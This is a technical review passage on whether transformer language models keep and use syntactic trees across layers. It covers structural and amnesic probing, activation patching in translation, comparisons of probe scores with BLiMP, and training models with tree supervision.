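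Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. Their algorithm reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2's vectors. It needs the vectors at every position of a layer, and it finds each token by running the model on candidates until one reproduces the observed vector.

The theorem rules out strict erasure in these models. After "The keys to the cabinet", the final-layer vector at "cabinet" still identifies all five words, and a sufficiently powerful probe could work out their tree. But this doesn't explain the decline, because the middle-layer vectors identify the words too. The vectors in a transformer with random weights also identify them, even though probes recover little syntax from those vectors. The theorem also doesn't cover masked models such as BERT, which provide much of the evidence about late layers.

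Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true only if "information" includes everything that a probe with unlimited computing power could extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a code that assigns each sentence its own whole number. The number determines everything about the sentence, but no simple probe could use it to identify the verb.

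*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers. The distances between texts also grow with depth, but mainly because the vectors get longer. After rescaling, the distances stay roughly stable, so the greater distances at the last layer don't mean that this layer separates texts better.

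A more useful definition of loss therefore has to say who is reading. Hewitt and colleagues use the following one, where Y is the property, R is the vector and 𝒱 is a family of probes, such as all linear ones:

H𝒱(Y | R) = the smallest average of −log f[R](Y) over all probes f in 𝒱

I𝒱(R → Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y | R)

The function f[R](Y) is the probability that a probe gives to the correct answer, so I𝒱 measures how much the vector improves the predictions of the best probe in the family 𝒱. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, I𝒱 is ordinary mutual information, which cannot rise from one layer to the next because of the data-processing inequality. If 𝒱 is more limited, I𝒱 can rise and fall across layers. "Erased" then means that no probe in a stated family can recover the tree. A fair family would resemble the model's later components.

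### Stronger probes

If the late layers store the tree in a mildly non-linear form, a slightly stronger probe should remove most of the decline. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) showed that a non-linear version of the structural probe with the same number of parameters recovers trees better in all six languages tested. At least part of the tree is therefore stored non-linearly.

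Non-linear probes appear to gain little over linear ones at the last layer. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) trained their own non-linear variant on every layer of BERT. At the last layer, it reached a UUAS of 69.7% in BERT-base, against 66.7% for the linear probe, and 60.8% against 60.1% in BERT-large. The two probes' scores followed similar curves across the layers. The study was small, and the probe's exact form is uncertain because the printed formula turns each word into a single number, which would put all the words of a sentence on a line. But the attention-shaped probe in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, which outperforms a symmetric one, also scored highest in BERT's middle layers.

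Part of the decline may arise because word identity, which gives a syntactic probe useful clues, becomes harder to read. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by giving the probe the word's original embedding B along with its vector R at the chosen layer. They then subtracted the score of a probe that received only the embedding:

score(B and R) − score(B alone)

The difference measures what the layer adds to the word's embedding. In ELMo, measured the usual way, information about the type of a word's dependency link fell from 0.99 bits at the first layer to 0.81 at the second. When the probe also received the embedding, it fell only from 1.00 to 0.87, so more than a quarter of the decline came from information that the embedding already contained. The differences between layers for link types also shrank in RoBERTa. The part-of-speech information that layers added to the embedding lasted much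 deeper into the network than the usual method suggests. The same method could be applied to structural probes, which have to find the links as well as name them.

Word identity also fades in newer models, while some grammatical information does not. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and for its inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, a linear probe read inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth, but its accuracy on base forms declined with depth. A small neural probe did slightly better on base forms, but it improved more on random labels, so its extra accuracy is doubtful evidence about what the models encode. The information that "keys" is plural, which is needed to choose "are", thus stays easy to read. But that information is also visible in the word itself, so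 this result doesn't show that the model keeps the link between "keys" and its verb.

There is also some evidence about relations between words. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that probes of the final layers of Qwen3 models can still identify who is meant to leave in "John promised Mary to leave". How much of the tree remains readable evidently depends on the part being probed.

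### Removing a property and finding it again

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested more directly whether a failed probe means that information is gone. It removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT by training a linear classifier, deleting the directions the classifier used, and repeating until linear classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common label. It then ran the rest of the network on the altered vectors and used new probes to look for that information in later layers.

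After removal in one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. The information had therefore survived in a form that no linear probe could read, and later layers made it readable again. Removal in the second half led to losses of 17 to 46 points. Those layers may hold less recoverable information, or too few layers may remain to recover it.

These figures are for unmasked words. When the word was masked, removal from the second layer left later probes at only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% from guessing the most common label. BERT has to infer a masked word's part of speech from its neighbours, so information removed from the lower layers may be harder to recover.

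The late layers also still used the property. With visible words, removing parts of speech damaged word prediction most at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than removing the same number of random directions. If the model had erased the property by then, removing it would not have done this much damage. However, parts of speech are not a tree, and the removal method was imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two newer methods remove a property with less damage to everything else.

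### Moving a probe between layers

Applying one layer's probe to another layer can reveal recoding that a layer profile misses. Some properties keep much the same format throughout a model. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that probes for numbers in Llama 1B work across its layers, with only minor shifts. By contrast, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for a model's preferences between tasks worked well throughout a late block of layers but transferred poorly between that block and an early one.

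A failed transfer shows only that the old probe doesn't fit. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), merely removing the numbering from the sentences lowered the accuracy of frozen probes from 21–29% to 11–12%. Only retraining the probe can show whether a layer still contains information that the old one misses.

*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to Greek, where a case ending marks the subject of a clause, so the subject can come before or after the verb. One pair of sentences, translated word for word, is "The teacher that the student likes leaves" and "The teacher that likes the student leaves". In Greek, both mean that the student likes the teacher. Zacharopoulos and colleagues call the subject-first order canonical and the verb-first order non-canonical. They generated 128 such sentences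 from templates for the main experiment and 1,024 for a larger check.

The main model was Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek-English model built on Llama 3.1. The other two were an instruction-tuned version of it and Plutus-8B, which had extra training on Greek financial text. The three models are closely related, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be.

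For each sentence and layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues reduced all the word vectors after "that" to four numbers: their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). They then trained logistic regression probes to predict the word order from these four numbers alone. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards chance at the end. Probes trained on any layer from about 5 to 19 also worked on many other layers.

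They then trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 together and applied it to each earlier layer. It labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences as canonical in a contiguous group of early layers. They conclude from this, and from a reversal in the probe's coefficients around layer 22, that late layers recode information about word order towards the canonical form rather than simply losing it.

The 99.3% is not good evidence for this, because the same probe also labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical. It gave nearly every sentence the same label and was right 49.3% of the time. A shifted threshold is enough to produce this. The probe computes a score

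w · x + b

from the four numbers x, and labels a sentence canonical if the score is above zero. If all four numbers tend to be larger or smaller in the early layers than in the late ones, every early sentence can land on the same side of zero, whatever its word order. Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that lost information would give scattered errors rather than such a uniform bias, but a badly placed threshold gives uniform errors too.

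The AUC is better evidence because adding the same amount to every score can change the labels but not the AUC. Here the AUC is the chance that a random canonical sentence scores higher than a random non-canonical one. In the early layers, the late probe's AUC was significantly below 50%, so it tended to score non-canonical sentences higher, which a shifted threshold can't explain.

The reversal in the coefficients supports the same interpretation. In separate probes for each layer, a feature that indicated non-canonical order up to about layer 22 indicated canonical order in later layers. The pattern also appeared in the larger set of sentences and in the two related models. But the probes' accuracy is falling towards chance in the last layers, so the coefficients there are based on a weak signal.

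Even a solid reversal would be a reversal in four summary numbers, and these can flip while the format of word order stays the same. Suppose that a sentence's vector is c + u in the canonical order and c − u in the other, where u encodes the order and c is everything else. If the average of the d entries is close to zero, their variance is about

(‖c‖² + ‖u‖² ± 2c · u) / d

with a plus sign for canonical order. If c · u is positive in a middle layer and negative in a late one, canonical order first raises the variance and later lowers it, although u hasn't changed at all. A probe on the full vectors could compute u · x and rank the sentences correctly at both layers. Zacharopoulos and colleagues consider it telling that all four features reverse together, but all four come from the same values, and a few extreme ones could move several of them at once.

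Token summaries also capture syntax poorly. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* found that averaging over tokens weakened the similarity between sentences with the same structure, and a four-number summary preserves far less than an average vector.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues note that their probe is linear, that their templates may leave regularities in word choice, and that they tested only one construction in one language. Subject-first order is always the canonical one in their sentences, so the late layers might be moving towards the more frequent form rather than a particular syntax. They also note that only an intervention could establish recoding conclusively.

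A more important limit for syntactic trees is that both Greek sentences have the same dependency tree, because "student" is the subject of "likes" wherever it stands. A structural probe should give the same distances for both, so the study can't show whether those distances are erased, recoded or harder to read. Training a probe on a middle layer and applying it to a late one would address this directly. The comparison should allow for a change of scale, since longer vectors would otherwise make every distance too large.

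### Text already read and text about to be written

A model needs some structure for the words it will generate next, and late layers may also contain that structure. But a treebank probe tests for links between words already in the input. Translation separates the two structures, because the original and its translation can have different word orders.

*Separating Syntax from Language* used pairs of unfinished translations. In one, the model is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has reached "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture" (car), because the French noun comes before this adjective. In the other, it is translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective "rode" (red) comes next. The researchers then copied internal vectors from the Dutch run into the French one at a chosen layer, a method called activation patching, and recorded which word became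 most likely.

When the vector was copied from an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the model still predicted "voiture". From layer 14, it predicted "verte", the French word for "green", so the word order came from the Dutch prompt but the language and content still came from the French one. From layer 17, it predicted the Dutch word for "green", and from layer 19, the Dutch word for "red". Later layers can still take from the French prompt whatever the copied vector does not yet determine. The target word order must therefore be settled by layer 14, before the language and the content.

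Averaged over all the language pairs for such noun phrases, the largest increases in probability were:

| Model | Only the word order changes | Order and language change | Order, language and content change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.09 at layer 14 | 0.21 at layer 16 | 0.55 at layer 25 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.10 at layer 11 | 0.52 at layer 19 | 0.65 at layer 31 |
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.02 at layer 7 | 0.12 at layer 12 | 0.23 at layer 19 |

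The sequence was the same in eight of nine combinations of model and construction. In the ninth, Llama 3 settled the word order and the language at the same layer. The effects of word order alone are small, and in mGPT they are close to zero. The study covers only three constructions in short, artificial sentences.

The logit lens shows something similar when Llama 3 translates the German for "the red apple" into French. The middle layers rank the English word "apple" above "red". The word is still English, but the noun already comes first, as it will in French.

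A model can thus hold the structure of a phrase it has not yet written, at about the depth where probes best recover the trees of text it has read. If the structure of upcoming text takes up more of the vector in later layers, a probe for links between earlier words would do worse there even though those layers still hold a lot of syntax. This idea fits the experiment by Voita and colleagues with grammatical labels, in which information about what lies to a word's left faded while information about what lies to its right grew. However, *Separating Syntax from Language* did not track the structure of the original sentence, so it can't show that the structure of upcoming text replaces it.

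The same distinction suggests another explanation for the Greek reversal. After "that", both versions of the example contain the words "the", "student", "likes" and "leaves", in different orders. At those four positions, the model has to predict "student", "likes", "leaves" and a full stop in the canonical order, but "the", "student", "leaves" and a full stop in the other. If late vectors mostly reflect the next word, the probe may be comparing an upcoming verb with an upcoming article in the late layers, while in the middle layers it compares the effects of context on the same four words. The coefficients could then change sign even if the model has not recoded the clause it has read.

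Probing only the vector at "leaves" would test this. There, both versions have the same earlier words, current word and next symbol. If a probe on the full vector still reversed between the middle and late layers, the upcoming word could not explain the reversal, and the case for recoding would be much stronger.

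## Whether models use the tree when they predict

A probe can show that a model's internal representations encode a syntactic tree, but the model may still predict words without using it. Researchers can check whether models with more readable trees make fewer grammatical mistakes, but this shows only a correlation. They can also change the syntactic information inside a model and see whether its predictions change accordingly, or train a model on trees and see whether its grammar improves.

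### Thirty-two models compared

Agarwal and colleagues tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. They used three probes to measure how well trees could be read from the models' vectors: the structural probe, a variant that can only rotate the vectors and stretch their axes, and a probe that identifies each word's head. As a control, a fourth probe predicted the distance between two words in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. It compared only words with the same part of speech, so syntax was of little use.

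With one data point per model, they fitted

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

where y is BLiMP accuracy, x is the probe's score on the grammatical sentences and ε is the error. If models with more readable trees were better at grammar, β₁ would be clearly above zero.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Share of variation explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Rotate-and-stretch variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
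| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | none |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 3.2% |

No syntax probe reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and the control does about as well as the best of them. At the layers chosen for the head-picking probe, the control does reach the threshold (p = 0.031).

Among the 13 phenomena, the only significant relation was for words like "herself", which must match the noun they refer to. The structural probe's score explained 27% of the variation between models on these words, but the head-picking probe's score explained almost none. For subject-verb agreement, where the tree would be expected to matter most, the slopes were slightly negative and far from significant. The control probe explained 30% of the variation on irregular word forms, a task it has no obvious connection to. One significant result among 13 phenomena is therefore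 weak evidence that the tree is responsible.

Across the 32 models, the slope of BLiMP score on UUAS is 0.133 with a p-value of 0.117, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. Ten extra points of UUAS could go with anything from a slightly lower BLiMP score to one that is three points higher. The data are therefore consistent with either no relation or a modest positive one.

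A null result across models is also weak evidence about how any single model works. Suppose every model used its tree to find the subject of a verb, and the models differed mainly in how well they handled irregular plurals. The tree would then matter in all 32 models without explaining the differences between them.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore also checked, within each model, whether the structural probe found the critical link in the same pairs that the model got right. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". The test used two difficult sets for agreement and two for questions with a missing object. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched 40% to 60% of the time for most models, around the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

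The match rate is not a sensitive measure, though. Suppose a model gets 95% of the pairs right and a probe finds the critical link in half of them. If the two results are unrelated, they match in 50% of cases. If all the model's errors fall on sentences where the probe missed the link, they still match in only 55%. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy when the probe finds the link with its accuracy when the probe misses it.

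The same kind of comparison for whole trees also gave little evidence that models use the tree when they predict. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with a significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right. But UUAS counts every link in the sentence, and most links, such as the one between "every" and "vase", don't affect whether the verb should be "aggravate" or "aggravates".

### Who is meant to leave

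In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is meant to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A reader who always picked the nearest noun would get the first sentence right and the second wrong. Lu and colleagues wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. They asked the model who was meant to leave, applied the output matrix to the vectors at every layer as in the logit lens, and trained linear probes. All three measurements were choices between two people, so guessing would score 50%.

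In the hardest case, the "promised" sentences put as questions to Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the model answered 25.0% correctly. The output matrix scored 66.7% at its best layer, and the best probe scored 90.3%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to use it. All three numbers need qualifying:

- The 25.0% is six sentences out of 24, and it depends on how the model is asked. When the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, accuracy rose to 50.0% in one format and 64.6% in another.
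- The 66.7% is also the output matrix's best score on all 48 sentences, including the easy ones, so it may not be specific to the "promised" type. It is a maximum over layers too. If the matrix guessed at random at each of the model's 28 layers, the best layer would typically get about 31 of 48 right, or 65%. Neighbouring layers tend to agree, so luck probably adds less than this, but it could account for much of the score.
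- The 90.3% is the best result over all layers and five combinations of word vectors. The probe may also have learned which verbs go with which answer. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from the training sentences, accuracy on the "promised" type fell by at least 30 points in every model except the largest.

That largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, gives the better evidence. Its probe scored 100% on the "promised" sentences, and with the default combination of vectors, a probe tested on unfamiliar verbs reached 94.4%. Yet when the model had to choose between two paraphrases, it got only 58.3% of these sentences right, compared with 95.8% of the "told" sentences. Lu and colleagues infer that scale doesn't close the gap. But when the options were presented in both orders, the model scored 93.8% or 95.8% on the "promised" sentences, which nearly closes it. Another way of scoring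 the answers gave only 50.0% on these sentences. The gap at 14 billion parameters therefore seems to depend on how the model is tested, and 24 sentences are too few to settle the matter.

Lu and colleagues also pushed the vectors of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, with increasing force, along the direction that a probe used to tell the two answers apart. This corrected none of the model's 18 wrong answers on the "promised" questions. Replacing whole vectors with those from another sentence did help, most of all at layer 26, ten layers above the layer where the probe did best. In the base model, which has had no instruction tuning, the two layers were the same. These results suggest that the tuned model's answer doesn't depend on the direction the probe uses. They don't show that replacing vectors helped because of syntax, since a whole vector carries much more than the relation between two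 words.

### Editing a half-built tree

"Even though the band left the party" must be followed by a new subject, as in "I stayed", if "the party" is what the band left, or by a verb, as in "went on", if "the party" is the subject of the next clause. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-2 represents the syntactic tree of an unfinished sentence like this one, and whether changing that representation changes what the model predicts.

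Their probes imitate a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the parser looks at the top two. It can link them in one direction, link them in the other, or leave them separate and take in the next word. Let s₁ and s₂ be the words at the roots of the two partial trees. The most successful probe gives each action a the probability

P(a) ∝ exp(eₐ · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + bₐ)

where h₁ and h₂ are GPT-2's vectors for s₁ and s₂, MLP is a small neural network, and eₐ and bₐ are trained weights. A full set of these decisions determines the tree. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) later trained the same kind of probe on another left-to-right model, Pythia-70m.

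A second probe chose its actions from the distances and depths that Hewitt and Manning's probes measure. It made a link more likely when the measured distance between two words was small, and it took the shallower word as the head. This probe parsed less well than the one with the neural network.

Before editing GPT-2's internal states, Eisape and colleagues replaced "left" with "performed", a verb that can't take "the party" as its object. GPT-2 then assigned a higher probability to "went on", and the neural-network probe was less likely to link the noun to the verb. The parse recovered by the probe and the model's prediction therefore changed together within a single model.

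For the edit itself, they moved GPT-2's vectors in small steps towards one of the two readings:

h ← h + ε ∇P(a | h)

The gradient ∇P points in the direction that most increases the probe's confidence in action a, and ε is a small step size. GPT-2 then computed the probabilities of possible continuations from the edited vectors. With the neural-network probe, editing the vectors towards the reading in which "the party" is a subject made "went on" more likely, and editing them towards the other reading favoured continuations that fit it. The edits had these effects at several layers of both the smallest and the largest GPT-2.

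The effect was greatest at layer 2 of the smallest model. Eisape and colleagues report it as roughly eightfold, or 3 nats, but these figures disagree, because eightfold is 3 bits and 3 nats would be about twentyfold. They describe the effects overall as small in absolute terms.

This is direct evidence that a partial parse influences next-word prediction, but the edits also affected continuations that fit both readings or neither, and not in the predicted way. The edits may have changed more than the parse, because a gradient can increase a probe's confidence by changing anything the probe responds to, including word meaning.

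The distance-based probe failed this test because edits made with it did not shift GPT-2's predictions as expected. The structural probe it builds on recovers trees from GPT-2 about as well as from BERT models of similar size, so recovering a tree well from distances evidently doesn't guarantee that changing those distances will change the prediction. The most effective layer to edit is also well below layer 8, where Vigneaux and colleagues found this model's trees easiest to read. An early edit has more layers in which to take effect, so editing the layer with the most readable tree need not influence the output most.

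### Taking syntax out of BERT

Instead of changing the parse, one can delete a property and see how much worse the model predicts words. *Amnesic Probing* applied its removal method to six properties at BERT's last layer, again with random deletion of the same size for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT identified about 94% of the visible words. Five of the properties concern grammar:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
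|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The experiment can't show whether BERT uses the type of each link. Accuracy dropped to 7.1%, but the procedure had deleted 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and random deletion lowered accuracy nearly as much. When BERT had to guess hidden words, the procedure deleted every dimension, and accuracy was 4.7% with either kind of deletion.

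The results for part of speech are much more convincing because random deletion of the same size did far less harm. Deleting the broad part of speech lowered accuracy on hidden words from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random deletion lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was concentrated in function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Knowing the part of speech narrows the choice much more for a determiner than for a noun, because there are few determiners and thousands of nouns.

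Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that probes can read but the model doesn't use. Probes find them with about 84% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. But deleting this information from the last layer slightly raised prediction accuracy on visible words and lowered it by at most 1.5 points on hidden words.

Deleting phrase boundaries before the last layer, again for hidden words, did the most harm in the middle layers, at layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and layer 6 for the end. BERT thus seems to use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and then carry them to the last layer, where they no longer affect the prediction. The harm was small even in the middle layers, at least for the start of a phrase. But the pattern is what we would expect if BERT used some syntax as an intermediate step in prediction, leaving traces that a probe can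 still find.

### Swapping a verb in thirteen models

Chen and Chin tested newer and larger models, but measured the effect on other internal vectors instead of on words. Without changing the text of "What did she expect him to eat?", they replaced the vector for "expect" with the vector for "think" from "What did she think he ate?". If the later vectors reflect clause structure, "what" and "him" should move farther apart in the structural probe's space, and "him" and "eat" should move closer together. Replacing the vector for "think" with the one for "expect" should reverse both changes.

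All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. In 11 models, including those 8, both changes from at least one of the two swaps did. The changes were typically between 0.2 and 0.6, on distances of about 2 to 3. Swapping two verbs that take the same kind of clause had no consistent effect, so disturbing the vectors can't by itself explain the changes. Among the exceptions, one distance in Qwen3-4B grew by 0.35 when it should have shrunk.

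The swap worked best at layer 1, where a vector represents little more than the word itself, so it resembles giving the model the odd question "What did she think him to eat?". Later vectors should respond to the verb in any model that reads context, but the two distances moved in opposite directions, which is a more specific effect than a general disturbance would produce. Chen and Chin conclude that clause structure is causally active among the model's representations, but they leave open whether the model's behaviour relies on it. Testing that would require changing the distances themselves at a middle layer and measuring the probabilities of the words that follow.

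### Training models on trees

If the tree helps prediction, a model that learns to build better trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, added a training loss term that gets smaller as vectors better reflect phrase structure. The term applies to a few attention heads in one layer and leaves the architecture unchanged.

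Let hⱼ be the combined output of those heads at word j, scaled to length 1. It summarises the sentence up to that word. The method scores how independent the stretch from word i to word j is of its surroundings:

I(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖

Here orth(x, y) is what remains of x after removing its component along y, so each term is 1 if the two vectors are perpendicular and 0 if they are parallel. In the example sentence from earlier, "chase the mice" occupies words 5 to 7, and the correct way to split it is "chase" and "the mice". That split scores I(5, 5) + I(6, 7), while the wrong split, "chase the" and "mice", scores I(5, 6) + I(7, 7). The loss for this phrase is

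log(e^right + e^wrong) − right

where "right" and "wrong" stand for the two scores. Training therefore makes the correct split score higher than the alternative.

They trained 16-layer models on news text with parser-made trees, applying the extra loss to two of the eight attention heads in layer 12. Accuracy on BLiMP rose from 72.2% to 74.8%. On SyntaxGym, which tests how surprising particular words are where grammar allows or forbids them, it rose from 71.9% to 80.0%. With random trees, BLiMP accuracy still rose to 73.4%, but SyntaxGym accuracy stayed at 71.8%. So the SyntaxGym gain depended on correct trees, but nearly half of the BLiMP gain did not.

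Although grammar improved, word prediction got slightly worse on news text like that used in training, where perplexity rose from 21.6 to 22.3. It improved on the Penn Treebank, where perplexity fell from 49.1 to 44.6. The grammar gains were smaller for a model already trained on far more text. When Nandi and colleagues continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the tree loss improved BLiMP by 1.2 points and SyntaxGym by 1.6. A large model may already have learned most of what the trees could add, or what it has already learned may be harder to change, as they suggest.

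They also recovered trees from the trained heads' counterparts in all the other layers. Agreement with the parser's trees was near random at layer 1, reached about 95% at layer 12 and was near random again at layer 16. They conclude that the upper layers apply a non-syntactic function to the syntax built at layer 12. This is an extreme form of the rise and fall described in earlier sections, yet the model's grammar had improved. Making syntax readable at the last layer is therefore not the only way to improve grammar.

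However, the fall to near random exaggerates what the upper layers lose. The measurement covers only heads with the same numbers as the trained ones, and a head in layer 16 has no special connection to the head with the same number in layer 12. It also detects only one geometric pattern. A structural probe trained on the full vectors might still find much of the tree.

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) adds syntactic trees directly to existing models. An external parser finds the phrases in a sentence, and a side branch turns each phrase into a vector. At every layer, attention can add information from these phrase vectors to the model's word vectors, and a trained gate controls how much is added through each head.

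| BLiMP accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Further training without trees | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Further training with the tree branch | 83.1% | 84.6% |

The middle row is the fair baseline, so the trees add about two points in one model and four in the other. The quality of the trees matters. Qwen scored 78.3% with trees from a weaker parser, 74.4% with random trees and 60.6% with permuted ones. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is acceptable, Llama with trees did better than the original model, but Qwen with trees did worse.

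Some of the BLiMP gain could come from information about later words, which ordinary left-to-right models don't have. The branch hides each phrase until the model reaches the phrase's last word, but the parser has already processed the whole sentence. Later words can therefore affect how the parser analyses an early phrase and which layer receives it.

Gao and colleagues also trained structural probes on the models. With the branch, UUAS rose mainly in the lower and upper layers, and they take this as support that the gains reflect a more syntactic internal geometry. If so, grammar might improve because the branch restores syntax in the upper layers. But the branch writes a parser's output into the vectors, which should make trees easier to read whether or not the predictions use them. The paper also doesn't test whether the change in the lower layers or the upper layers matters.

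The design makes the upper layers an unlikely source of the gain. Each layer reads phrases from one level of the tree, starting at the bottom. Layers beyond the tree's height read only the phrase at the top, which covers the whole sentence and isn't available before the last word. In a short test sentence, the branch therefore adds nothing new in most upper layers until the sentence ends. Any extra syntactic information there must come from lower layers or from the adapters trained alongside the branch. Switching the branch off in one group of layers at a time would show where the improvement in grammar arises.

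### A working step or a by-product

The evidence that models use syntax is strongest for specific facts about words: a word's part of speech in BERT, its grammatical number in the experiments by Lasri and colleagues, and which verb a noun belongs to in GPT-2. It is weakest for the tree distances that structural probes measure. Those distances don't reliably predict which models get the grammar right, or on which sentences, and edits based on them did not steer GPT-2. The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues also matched distant pairs just as well without the readable depth.

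Both findings make sense if the distances are a by-product of copying information between syntactic heads and their dependents. That copying would be useful, since a verb's form depends on its subject and an object's meaning depends on its verb. It could also produce a rough version of the tree layout that Coenen and colleagues constructed, because that layout needs only local steps. Words one link apart would then share a lot of information and words five links apart very little, even if no part of the network ever compared distances.

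This account fits the finding by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues that BERT gets worse at grammar when training suppresses attention along dependency links. It would also explain why losing the layout near the output does so little harm. Once the information that "cats" is plural has reached "chase", or the model has used it to choose "chase" over "chases", the distance between the two words serves no further purpose.

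The account isn't proven, and attention heads could in principle use the distances. A head that compares two words by the dot product of their coordinates in the probe's space would give more weight to words that are close in the tree, provided the vectors have similar lengths there. One could test for this by rotating all the word vectors of a sentence together within that space. The rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the structural probe would recover the same tree, with the same UUAS. If the model still predicted as well as before, the distances would be enough for whatever it does with those dimensions. If its grammar got much worse, the model would depend on what the individual directions mean, which a structural probe doesn't measure.
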